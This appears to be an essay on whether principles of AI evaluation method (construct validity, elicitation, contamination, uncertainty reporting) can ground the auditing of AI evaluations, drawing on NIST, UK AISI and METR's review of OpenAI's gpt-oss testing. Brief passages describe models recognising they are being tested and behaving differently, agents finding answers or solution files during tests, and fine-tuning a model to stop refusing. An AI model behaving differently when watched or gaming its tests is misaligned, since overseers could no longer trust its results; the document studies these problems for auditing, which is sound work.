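# Lasting principles of AI evaluation method and their use as a basis for auditing

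## Audit process, evaluation tools and the principles between them

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI system, with scoring rules, used to support a claim about the system. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, governments use them to judge what new models can do, and customers use them to compare products. In an audit, an independent examiner checks evidence against stated requirements, called criteria, and reports a conclusion. Auditors have examined company accounts this way for well over a century but have only recently begun to examine AI evaluations.

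Established professions teach their members an agreed body of knowledge and examine them on it. AI auditing has no settled body of knowledge. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, contrast it with finance, healthcare and software, where auditors can rely on standardized tools, metrics and expertise. A syllabus built from today's AI tests would soon need rewriting, because models solve the tests or new kinds of system make them irrelevant. One built only from general audit procedure would teach auditors to keep good records but not to tell a good test from a bad one. The remaining option, between these two, is to teach principles of method, which are rules of sound measurement that do not refer to any particular test, tool or model. It is an open question whether those principles outlast the tools, and whether they are specific enough for examiners to test auditors on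 them and for auditors to judge evaluations by them.

### How an evaluation runs

AI evaluations are built from test items, each a single question or task. An item can be as small as a multiple-choice question or as large as a simulated company network that the AI system has to break into. A benchmark is a fixed set of items that evaluators reuse to compare systems.

Before running an evaluation, the evaluator sets the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts, the tools the system may use, and a limit on how much computation it may use. Evaluators usually count computation in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. An agent, a system that takes many actions in a row, also needs an agent framework, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. After the run, a program can score the output by comparing an answer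 with a key or checking whether an attack succeeded, and a person or another model can grade an essay. Finally, the evaluator writes a report with the scores, some account of the settings, and a claim about what the scores mean.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated network of this kind, a "cyber range" named The Last Ones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that no model it tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped the same models at 10 million tokens would have correctly recorded failures. But if the evaluator had then claimed that these models could not take over such a network, the claim would have been false because the token limit was too low, even though the item and the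 scoring rule were sound.

Every evaluation has a gap between the score and the claim. Evaluators want to know about a construct, an ability or tendency that nobody can observe directly, such as skill at attacking computer networks. In this example, they observe only whether particular runs on a particular network succeeded.

Other writers use "evaluation" more broadly. In the *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it covers any documented determination of how far something meets a set of criteria, and testing is one method among many. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the organizations that operate AI systems. The narrower sense, tasks plus scoring rules, is the useful one for an auditor who has to decide how much weight to give a test result.

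### How auditing an evaluation differs from running one

An evaluator tests a model and produces a score. An auditor then examines that score and the claim based on it, and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The auditor may repeat some of the tests, or may not prompt the model at all.

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations, in which outside teams apply their own methods to a model, from methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how OpenAI tested the model and interpreted the results. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers in the trained network) it published for anyone to download. The tests involved large-scale retraining of the model, which few organizations outside the major laboratories have the equipment and expertise to repeat.

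A methodology review is not a full audit. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The gpt-oss reviewers had some of that access but no published standard to review against. Still, their work is a well-documented case of outsiders examining an evaluation without running it. The claim in question had the form "this model cannot do X."

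### One claim and the knowledge needed to check it

Anyone can retrain a model with open weights, so OpenAI had to consider both what gpt-oss-120b could do on release and what an attacker could turn it into. To simulate an attacker, its researchers trained the model further to stop it refusing harmful requests and to improve its skills in biology and hacking, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning. In the model's system card, OpenAI concluded that even then the model did not reach "High" capability, a danger threshold in the company's policy on severe risks. It is hard to establish that a model cannot do something, because a failure may come from the model's limits or from a weak attempt to draw out the capability.

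The reviewers included METR (2025), a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. METR's work relied partly on knowledge of audit process, which includes how to plan the work, protect independence, gather evidence and keep working papers that let another auditor retrace the reasoning. OpenAI limited the scope to recommendations that concerned better elicitation or additional tests, bore on catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether releasing the weights was wise. It first received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR reports that its conclusions did not change, but that at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences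 between the published paper and the earlier draft.

A financial auditor would recognize all of this and could assess it without knowing anything about AI. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and at the lower ones auditors rely heavily on what the company supplies, as METR did here. But a reviewer could handle scope, access and confidentiality perfectly and still endorse a false claim, because none of these affects whether the tests were good.

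For that, METR needed to know the tools, especially ProtocolQA, a benchmark that OpenAI used to measure how well a model detects errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, so the ProtocolQA result seemed especially important. METR asked for more robustness checks. An earlier version of the benchmark turned out to overestimate performance, and OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models. Such knowledge is valuable but goes out of date. Knowing the defects of a replaced version of ProtocolQA is of little use to an auditor now, and the same will eventually be true of knowing the quirks of any agent framework, such as Inspect, the open-source one that AISI developed.

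METR's other questions drew on general principles of method rather than on audit procedure or familiarity with one benchmark. It asked why ProtocolQA belonged in the assessment. It also asked OpenAI to train the model on material closer to the test, to plot scores against computing effort, to state what money, skill and data the imagined attacker had, and to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by inability. These requests apply to almost any claim that a model cannot do something. An auditor can also use the principles to judge which faults matter most. A half-hearted attempt to draw out the model's abilities is more dangerous than a benchmark that overestimates performance, because it makes a "cannot" claim look stronger than it is, while the benchmark's error makes the claim look weaker.

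METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI answered that it decides by "a holistic process" and later said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. METR could therefore say much more about how OpenAI had gathered its evidence than about whether the evidence was enough.

### Four candidate principles

Auditors could catch many faults by applying such principles. NIST has observed that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. The main candidates for the middle of the syllabus are four principles on which the guidance documents already overlap a good deal.

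Construct validity is the degree to which scores support the intended claim about the construct. An auditor applies it by asking, for instance, whether success on a simulated network is evidence of skill against real ones. This question also involves external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions.

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools, computing effort and other settings so that a test shows the performance the evaluator wants to measure. The principle is that evaluators should document these adjustments so that readers can tell whether a model is incapable or was under-tested.

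Contamination is a model's exposure to test content before the test, which means its score no longer reflects performance on unseen items. Evaluators now have to control for contamination alongside a newer problem, evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is probably being tested and may behave differently as a result.

Reporting uncertainty means stating how far off a result could be, often with a confidence interval. This is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value at a stated rate over repeated samples. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a harder AISI cyber range, in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate still extends from about 74% to 100%.

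### What would make a principle durable, and what would make it specific enough

A principle is durable if it keeps its meaning after the tools and models change and auditors can still use it to find real faults. The second condition excludes principles like "evaluations should be sound", which keep their meaning but don't help auditors find faults. It would count against a principle if it needed a new definition for each generation of models, or if auditors applied it faithfully but found only harmless lapses and missed the errors that misled people.

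AISI's work on computing budgets shows the difference between a rule and the principle behind it. AISI measures cyber capability by the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It had earlier estimated the growth of that capability with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. For the newest models, raising the cap to 50 million tokens increased the task length from roughly 2 hours to 14. An audit manual with a precise rule of 2.5 million tokens would have led auditors to approve a serious underestimate. A requirement to report the budget, and to show whether scores were still rising when the test stopped, would have exposed the problem. The same requirement would have revealed no such problem on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, because every model leveled off within its usual budget.

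Zero Energy gives a little more evidence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, while both newer models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. "Cannot" was therefore a fair report of one model's attempts but wrong for its successors, and the range can no longer show how much further the best models could go. The auditor's questions about the number of runs, the settings and the likeness to real networks are the same as for The Last Ones. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from one institute and two tests of the same type, and AISI reported the first success on the earlier range only in April 2026. The evidence would be stronger if a principle had survived the move from question-and-answer tests to agents, or had lasted several decades in another field.

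A principle is specific enough if examiners can test people on it and competent auditors who apply it to the same file agree on whether the evaluator complied. It is not specific enough if exam candidates can recite it and still miss a fault planted in a sample report, or if examiners have no grounds for marking any plausible answer wrong.

The METR review suggests how easily that could happen. METR had asked for plots of score against computing effort for the biology and cyber evaluations. OpenAI published them for one evaluation, and METR counted the request as implemented, though a stricter reviewer could have called it partly met. Of the 17 recommendations, OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. These were written requests to one company about one model, and they were far more concrete than a principle.

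The two tests are hard to satisfy together because the quickest way to make auditors agree is to specify a number or name a benchmark, and both go out of date. A principle belongs in a body of knowledge only if auditors can agree on how to apply it without either one. Whether they can depends on what makes a criterion usable.

### NIST's choice of a framework over methods

NIST faced this choice when it planned a standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST defines verification as checking a system against its specification, and validation as checking it against the needs of its intended use. The document is to be a "zero draft," a preliminary text that NIST writes with public input and then hands to the private bodies that make voluntary standards. NIST decided not to prescribe methods because it judged that AI was developing too fast and testing methods were too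 much in flux. The standard would be an overarching framework, with an appendix cataloging methods that NIST said in advance would necessarily be incomplete.

The outline partly supports the case for principles. Its careful drafter expected methods not to last, and so put them in the appendices while keeping validity, reliability and uncertainty in the main text. Under the outline, reports should explain what the evaluators could and could not measure, how accurate and generalizable the results are, and why the evaluators made their choices. The outline gives less support to the other two candidate principles, since contamination comes up only in the appendices and elicitation has no heading of its own.

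The outline is not specific enough. It calls for documentation of how the work "followed appropriate procedures throughout," but two auditors could disagree about what counts as "appropriate." Some of that looseness is natural in an outline, and some of it suits the companies whose systems evaluators would test. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, praised NIST for offering a framework "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). The argument that the field is changing too quickly to prescribe methods is a good one, even when industry makes it, but a standard without definite requirements is hard to fail.

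Brundage and colleagues make much the same division, standardizing the audit process but leaving auditors free to choose their methods. They add that auditors must safeguard construct validity, a principle of method that limits this freedom.

At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed the testing draft as an outline, while its companion on documentation had become a full public draft. In August, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for organizations to design assessments that fit their own needs. It is again meant to be flexible. NIST has also begun to write guidance for specific types of evaluation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on benchmarks for language models, with comments open until March 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed in November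 and covers tests of how much an AI system adds to what people can do.

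## What successive guidance documents agree on

In addition to NIST's guidance, an industry association, a research institute and an international network of government bodies published advice on how to run AI evaluations between 2024 and 2026. Much of the advice overlaps, but this is weak evidence that the principles are durable. Agreement would suggest that the rules don't depend on any one model or test if the evaluators had reached it somewhat independently, and over enough time for a bad rule to go out of date. Neither condition holds very well.

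### From an industry brief to an international network

In 2024 there was not much agreement to report. In *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced models, described the measurement of AI safety as relatively immature and said that researchers had little scientific consensus to draw on. It still thought that practitioners had started to agree on some early practices, and it set out to document the ones its member firms shared.

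A year later the research institute RAND compiled a broader collection, *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025). GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, the term in European law for models with many uses. RAND chose practices that might promote external validity, reproducibility (other people can repeat the work and get the same result) and internal validity (the result reflects what the evaluator set out to test rather than a flaw in the setup). The European Union's Code of Practice for such models now requires the same three qualities. RAND sorted its suggestions into design, implementation, execution and documentation, and drew on statistics, psychology, economics and biology as well as machine learning.

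The NIST draft on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, followed on January 30, 2026. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models, wrote it. The draft has a glossary and three sections, which cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. Compliance is voluntary. NIST wrote that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge, and asked commenters which practices in the draft were established and which were still emerging.

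In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society groups praised NIST's effort to improve validity and reproducibility and suggested ways to strengthen and expand it. Princeton researchers submitted findings on the reliability of AI agents in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Other government bodies were still citing the January draft in July.

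Those bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in San Diego in December 2025, and two months later UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should:

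- state their objectives before they start
- make their work transparent and, in principle, repeatable
- match the model's settings to the purpose of the test
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited
- report each evaluation separately
- write headline findings that non-specialists can understand
- strengthen validity
- consider different languages and cultures

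Members had not settled whether evaluations need a theory of how the measured trait could lead to harm, what evaluators should prioritize, what they should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, on automated evaluation of large language models. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators who run existing tests, and it covers the work in order, from choosing an objective to fixing bugs. It is much more detailed than the February list, with advice on version numbers, which records to keep, and using separate data for adjusting the prompts and for the final score.

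### Where the documents overlap

The table compares the Network's two documents with the reporting framework in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluation Cards* draws 730 recommendations from 52 papers that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards, selected from 748 candidates. Its column lists only the headings used to group the recommendations, so the papers may still address a subject that has no heading. The first six rows cover the four candidate principles, with separate rows for external validity and evaluation awareness, and the last three cover other recurring advice.

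| | UK AISI, February 2026 | Reuel and colleagues, June 2026 | International Network, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Term absent | "Tested constructs"; "validity" | Define the construct and give reasons for the tasks and metrics |
| External validity | Design protocols "with external context in mind" | No separate heading | Reflect conditions of use "as far as is practical" |
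| Elicitation | Test best-case or expected performance, depending on the objective, and describe the elicitation | No separate heading | Document every change, the reason for it and its effect |
| Contamination | Absent | "Contamination, gaming & awareness" | "Consider contamination risk" |
| Evaluation awareness | Absent | Same heading as contamination | Report it where the model expresses it |
| Uncertainty | Estimates are "critical for statistical validity" | No separate heading | Give standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals |
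| Stated objectives | Specify before developing or running the test | "Goals" | Specify before developing or running the test |
| Logs | Transcript analysis, as an example of quality control | "Run logging" | Keep full logs of inputs, outputs and interactions |
| Reproducibility | "In principle, repeatable" | "Replication & reproducibility" | Record model version, provider, code version and settings |

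Stated objectives, logs and reproducibility have the firmest support. They are also the easiest to agree on, because they don't require a shared view of what makes a good test. An evaluator can say they are testing medical judgment, give the model a vocabulary quiz, and keep perfect logs. The February list covers this problem only through its general advice to strengthen validity. In July the Network asked for the missing explanation of why the tasks and metrics fit the definition of the construct.

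The bodies agree on elicitation more than their terms suggest. NIST calls it performance optimization, while the Network calls it capability elicitation and adds that it does not always mean finding the model's best possible performance. The right level depends on the objective. An evaluator could therefore follow the guidance, document typical performance thoroughly, and still have poor evidence that the model cannot do something. The Network is similarly flexible about comparisons. It wants evaluators to score every model's output by the same rules, but lets them prompt each model differently when they want to know what each can do. This seems right, but it means an auditor has to decide what the evaluation was for before criticizing the prompts.

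Contamination gets the least attention. The July document covers it in two sentences of a bullet point about benchmark quality, which advise keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk. The February list omits it, but the Network said that list was not exhaustive, so the omission doesn't indicate disagreement. The Network called uncertainty critical in February, but its July document covers the reporting of uncertainty in only one sentence, in a list of common problems to look for while debugging. The Network did recommend repeated trials and a calculation of how many items a test needs, but it set no standard for how much uncertainty is too much.

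### A formal attempt to measure agreement

Guidance documents can make a field look more united than it is, because their writers choose what to include. Evals-Consensus, a project to build agreement on evaluation practice, asked people directly. It used the Delphi method, in which participants rate a set of proposals, see how the group answered, and rate them again. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026), a newsletter by researchers in the field, said the project followed a preregistered protocol, a plan fixed before data collection. Participants were to come from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice.

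Over two rounds, 121 participants from four stakeholder groups reached consensus on 27 of 32 practices (84%) and 73 of 109 more detailed sub-items (67%). The comparison is rough, since participants might have rejected a sub-item as optional rather than wrong. Still, the drop is what one would expect if people agree more readily on a principle than on its specific requirements, which auditors need to know.

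The project published its guidance in June after a public consultation, along with a statement of support signed by individuals and organizations. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the guidance covers how practitioners should construct, document, maintain and use evaluations, and how they should report the results.

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on what AI laboratories should do about safety, and found broad consensus. Two reviewers for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, rated the survey highly, but the *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* lists sampling bias among the survey's limitations, along with the gap between agreeing with a practice in the abstract and carrying it out. Both concerns apply to Evals-Consensus. Readers of the February newsletter could volunteer to participate, and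 people who volunteer probably care more than most about careful evaluation. Participants can also agree that evaluators should report their settings without committing to do so themselves.

Published evaluation results often omit the settings used. Reuel and colleagues built a tool that collects these results and checks how well they are documented. It covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the run, such as the prompt template or the setting that controls randomness. For the median benchmark, the tool found 10.7% of the documentation it looked for. Where a developer and an outside party had reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the reproducibility details and the developers supplied none. These figures cover only what the tool could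 gather from public sources, and developers may keep better records than they publish.

The missing details may well matter. When several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, and without the settings a reader often can't tell why. But an auditor who failed every evaluation with a missing setting would fail nearly everything in the collection. The auditor needs to know which omissions are serious, and the guidance does not rank them. The Network left open which steps evaluators with few resources should take first. France's evaluation institute has since proposed an answer. As UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes it, evaluators should work out what decision the evaluation will inform and which results would change it. An auditor could similarly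 treat an omission as serious if the missing information could have changed the decision.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of durability

The documents overlap considerably in their origins. By NIST's account, CAISI founded the Network in November 2024. CAISI also hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the AI 800-2 draft. The Network then built its July document on that draft. It took three design principles from the draft (comparability, external validity and cost control), and the titles of its two main sections closely follow those of the first two of NIST's three main sections. The Network also reused its own February passage on objectives almost word for word. In ISED's *What information should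 AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute described its disclosure proposals as consistent with both the NIST draft and the Network's guidance.

The same people also turn up repeatedly. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering evaluations in advance and reporting them. Its co-authors include Patricia Paskov, first author of the RAND suggestions, and Anka Reuel, first author of *Evaluation Cards*. Two other co-authors, Carlos Mougan and Wout Schellaert of the European Commission's AI Office, co-wrote an article on proportionate evaluation that the Network cites. *Evaluation Cards* has an author from Evals-Consensus.

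It is reasonable for specialists in a small field to draw on each other's work. But guidance documents produced this way are not independent confirmations of one another, and a mistake in an early one could easily pass into the rest. How much this matters depends on how their agreement is used. A course designer can rely on it to decide what to teach, however it came about, because a profession's body of knowledge is by definition what its members accept. But it is weak evidence of how long the course will stay useful.

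The short period is a bigger problem. All the guidance dates from 2024 to 2026, and most of the agreement from 2026 alone. A rule that NIST proposed in January and the Network adopted in July has lasted only six months. The origins of the principles may be better evidence that they will last. RAND borrowed from fields that had measurement problems long before AI evaluation existed, and the AI Evaluation Digest noted in February that reliability and construct validity have long been requirements in measurement science, and that AI evaluators are now emphasizing them again. If so, the documents agree partly because they draw on the same older ideas, and the age of those ideas is stronger evidence than the number of recent documents that repeat them.

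Researchers can directly test whether guidance lasts, as *What Should I Do?* (2026) did with guidelines for using AI in software engineering. The researchers drew up the guidelines, then deliberately waited a year while tools and working habits changed. They then presented the guidelines to a new sample of developers, inviting 4,000 people at Microsoft and others elsewhere, and marked each guideline whose adoption fell below 70%. A year is still short, and measuring adoption doesn't establish whether a rule catches errors. A more informative test of evaluation guidance would give reviewers a text from 2024 or 2025 and a set of newer evaluations with known faults, then count how many faults they found.

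### What the agreement leaves out

The most detailed agreement covers only a narrow part of the field. The Network's July document covers only off-the-shelf automated tests, mostly of capability. It excludes building new evaluations, assessments that need specialist expertise, studies of how much a model helps human users, and red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards. It also excludes agents, propensities (how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do), and the interpretation of results.

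The guidance leaves out agents, so it does not cover the kind of test that produced the most serious findings on the AISI cyber ranges. The Network expects many of its practices to apply to agents, but says that agents raise further issues, including their reliability, the design of the agent framework and the isolation of the test environment. In February its members had said that the field had yet to settle on best practice for evaluating AI systems more broadly. By July the Singapore institute had published proposals on that question, and UK AISI had named agents as a priority for the next round of guidance. It is therefore plausible that the principles carry over from question-and-answer tests to agents, but the Network has not yet worked this out in detail.

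The general rule, to document a test's settings and justify them by its purpose, still applies to tests of propensities, but the advice on how to follow it has to be different. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) is about these tests, which measure whether a model did the right thing with a given input, such as a question about the appropriate dose of a drug. Anthropic uses them to help decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it needs. In a capability test more success is better, but a model can be too cautious as well as too careless, so the scoring rule for a propensity test depends on a judgment about good behavior. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompts until a model succeeds at a hard task has learned what it can do, but one who keeps adjusting them until the model misbehaves may have learned little about how it behaves with ordinary users.

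The most awkward exclusion for auditors is the interpretation of results, because their main task is to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The section of NIST's draft with no counterpart in the Network's document is the one on analysis and reporting. METR had the same difficulty with OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability. An auditor could confirm that an evaluator had done everything the Network recommends and still not know whether the conclusion followed from the results. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft may help with another gap, the design of custom evaluations, but it is also unfinished. Its comment period ran until October 6, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

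### The objection from obsolescence

Some evaluators doubt that any of this guidance can last. Stella Biderman and colleagues warned in 2024 that best practices for evaluating language models can be obsolete within a year or two. Biderman has since co-written *Evaluation Cards*, which suggests the warning wasn't meant to discourage writing guidance. But if it applies to principles as well as procedures, a syllabus based on principles would become outdated as quickly as one based on benchmarks.

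Much of the July document looks likely to become outdated. The Network names two software packages, Inspect and Moonshot, discusses particular sampling settings, and suggests percentages for dividing up test items, though only as a rule of thumb. Other advice doesn't depend on current software. Evaluators should not report a score on the same items they used to adjust the prompts, and they should check an automatic grader against human judgment. Both recommendations seem likely to remain sound for future models.

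Recent benchmark failures also suggest that principles stay useful longer than recommendations of particular benchmarks. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, no longer reliably measured the most advanced models. Guidance that recommended the benchmark by name would have become obsolete that month. But OpenAI's reasons were flawed items and growing contamination, which an auditor trained on the principles would have known to look for.

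A procedure can also achieve less than expected while still being current. The February AI Evaluation Digest describes an analysis of 60 language-model benchmarks, which found that half were saturated, meaning their scores no longer separate the best models. Saturation depended mainly on a benchmark's age and size, and keeping test items private did not robustly protect against it. This does not refute the Network's advice to keep items private, because that advice concerns contamination, and a model can saturate an uncontaminated test by being good at it. But an auditor would be wrong to take private items as a sign that a benchmark is still informative.

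Fixed standards can also do harm. A company that has to meet a standard has a reason to keep meeting it after the standard has stopped working, and evaluators may put their effort into compliance instead of improving the test. AISI's old token cap would have done this kind of harm if a standard had required it, but the harm would have come from the number rather than the principle behind it.

The objection does apply to the principle about contamination. The usual definition covers only what a model saw before the test, but agents can now search for the answers online during the test or find solution files left in the test environment. The Network treats contamination, these shortcuts and evaluation awareness as separate problems, while Reuel and colleagues put "contamination, gaming & awareness" under one heading. A broader principle, such as that a model should not have information that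 makes its test performance unrepresentative, could cover all of them and might last. But an auditor who had learned only to look for test items in the training data would have had no particular reason to ask whether the model had internet access.

The principles can also conflict, and no change in technology will prevent that. Evaluators should publish enough for others to repeat their work, but published test items end up in training data. The Network listed this among its open questions in February. UK AISI reports that the Canadian institute's approach is to be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive data sets and techniques for bypassing safeguards. An auditor with confidential access could check the withheld material. The evaluator still has to decide what counts as sensitive, and may be tempted to include material that would embarrass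 the model's developer.

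## Construct validity: whether a test measures what it claims

Under current guidance, evaluators should define what they are measuring and explain why their tasks fit the definition. The guidance is less helpful to an outsider trying to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Psychologists have worked on that problem since the 1950s, because they also test for things they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. They have never agreed on a single method, but they have a fairly clear account of what a tester needs to argue and where the argument tends to fail.

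### Where the idea comes from

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which spent 1950 to 1954 deciding what testers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), wrote the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which describes a construct as a postulated attribute that shows in how people perform on a test. Some tests don't need a construct. An employer who hires people using a block-arranging test, for example, only needs the scores to predict good work. Validating a test becomes difficult when no outside measure is good enough to check it against.

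Their main example is an imaginary test, X. Students with high scores on X tend to have sweatier palms after hearing that they failed a psychology exam, with a correlation of 0.50 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, since ambitious students might sweat too, so the tester checks more predictions. If X measures anxiety, the scores should also correlate with other students' ratings of how tense the person is (0.45 in the example) and with scores on an existing anxiety scale (0.68). If X measures ambition, they should correlate with career aims and social class, but in the example those correlations are weak. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of predictions around a construct a nomological network. Testers gain confidence in the test as the predictions come true and the rival explanations fail.

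Cronbach and Meehl insisted that testers use "explicit, public steps of inference" to lay out the theoretical network that links a construct to observations. Someone who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and someone who includes repressed hostility can reasonably disagree, from the same evidence, about whether a test measures it. Cronbach and Meehl also thought testers should report how valid a test is, rather than just whether it is valid.

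Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service later broadened the idea. In *Validity*, Messick (1987) argued that construct validity is the only type of validity, and that the other supposed types are kinds of evidence for it. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take. Because this judgment is about what the scores mean, the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. The American testing standards now define validity similarly, tying it to "the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses" (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*).

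Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, made validity easier to judge by breaking the judgment into steps. The tester first writes out the argument that leads from the test responses to the interpretation and use of the scores, stating each inference and its assumptions. Validation then means checking that the argument is coherent and complete and that its assumptions are plausible. Kane added that strong evidence for one part of the argument doesn't make up for weakness in another.

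Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that Kane's method suits AI because a chain of inferences does little to explain what "reasoning" means, and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network. Freiesleben also rejects the psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter view that the construct must really exist and cause the scores, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning in that sense. An auditor can combine the two methods, using the network to help define the construct and the chain to help check what someone has concluded from the score.

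### The two main faults

Messick named two threats to construct validity and thought every assessment suffers from both to some extent. In construct underrepresentation, the test covers too little of the construct. A hacking evaluation with only find-the-bug puzzles would have this fault, because an attacker also has to move through a network without setting off alarms. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct.

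Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. A history test with difficult wording understates poor readers' knowledge of history, and a language model can similarly lose marks for putting the right answer in the wrong format. A student who already knows the passage in a reading test may score too high. Contamination is the same fault in language model testing. Cronbach and Meehl discussed a similar fault, writing that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their school performance, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. They wrote this decades before anyone trained a language model, which is modest evidence that the principle lasts.

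Irrelevant difficulty is the greater danger for a claim that a model cannot do something, like the one about gpt-oss-120b, while irrelevant easiness is the greater danger for a claim that a model diagnoses illness well. A test that is too narrow can undermine either claim.

An auditor also can't identify irrelevant variance without knowing how the construct is defined. Messick's example is skill at communicating mathematical ideas. It might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers counted it as part of a broader construct they called "mathematical power." An evaluator who leaves the construct vague can therefore answer almost any criticism by saying the disputed skill was part of it.

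### Building the argument for an AI evaluation

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapted the argument-based approach to machine learning. The evaluator states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, collects evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. In practice, this involves six tasks.

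The evaluator starts by defining the construct, including what it leaves out. Freiesleben recommends drawing the network before writing any test items. For reasoning, the network would include the narrow tasks that make it up, such as continuing sequences and solving logical syllogisms, and the neighboring abilities that should correlate with it, such as working memory. Evaluators often build the test first and name what it measures afterward. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into a single score, which people commonly read as a measurement of a model's safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). But "safety" covers many different behaviors, and an average of five benchmarks doesn't define it.

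Next, the evaluator should justify the tasks by explaining why a model with the ability would succeed, and by asking how a model without it could succeed and how a model with it could fail. Cronbach and Meehl similarly considered ambition as a rival explanation for sweaty palms.

Then the evaluator samples the items. Suppose the test has *n* items, and the scoring rule gives the model's answer to item *i* an error ℓᵢ, say 0 if right and 1 if wrong. The observed error is the average,

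R̂ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n,

and the evaluator wants to know R, the error the model would make on average over all problems of this kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make R̂ a good estimate of R: the model must not have trained on the items, the items must be independent draws from the same population of problems, and there must be enough of them. None of this helps if the evaluator has drawn the items from the wrong population. A large random sample of bar exam questions supports a claim about bar exam questions, and any claim about legal work needs a further argument.

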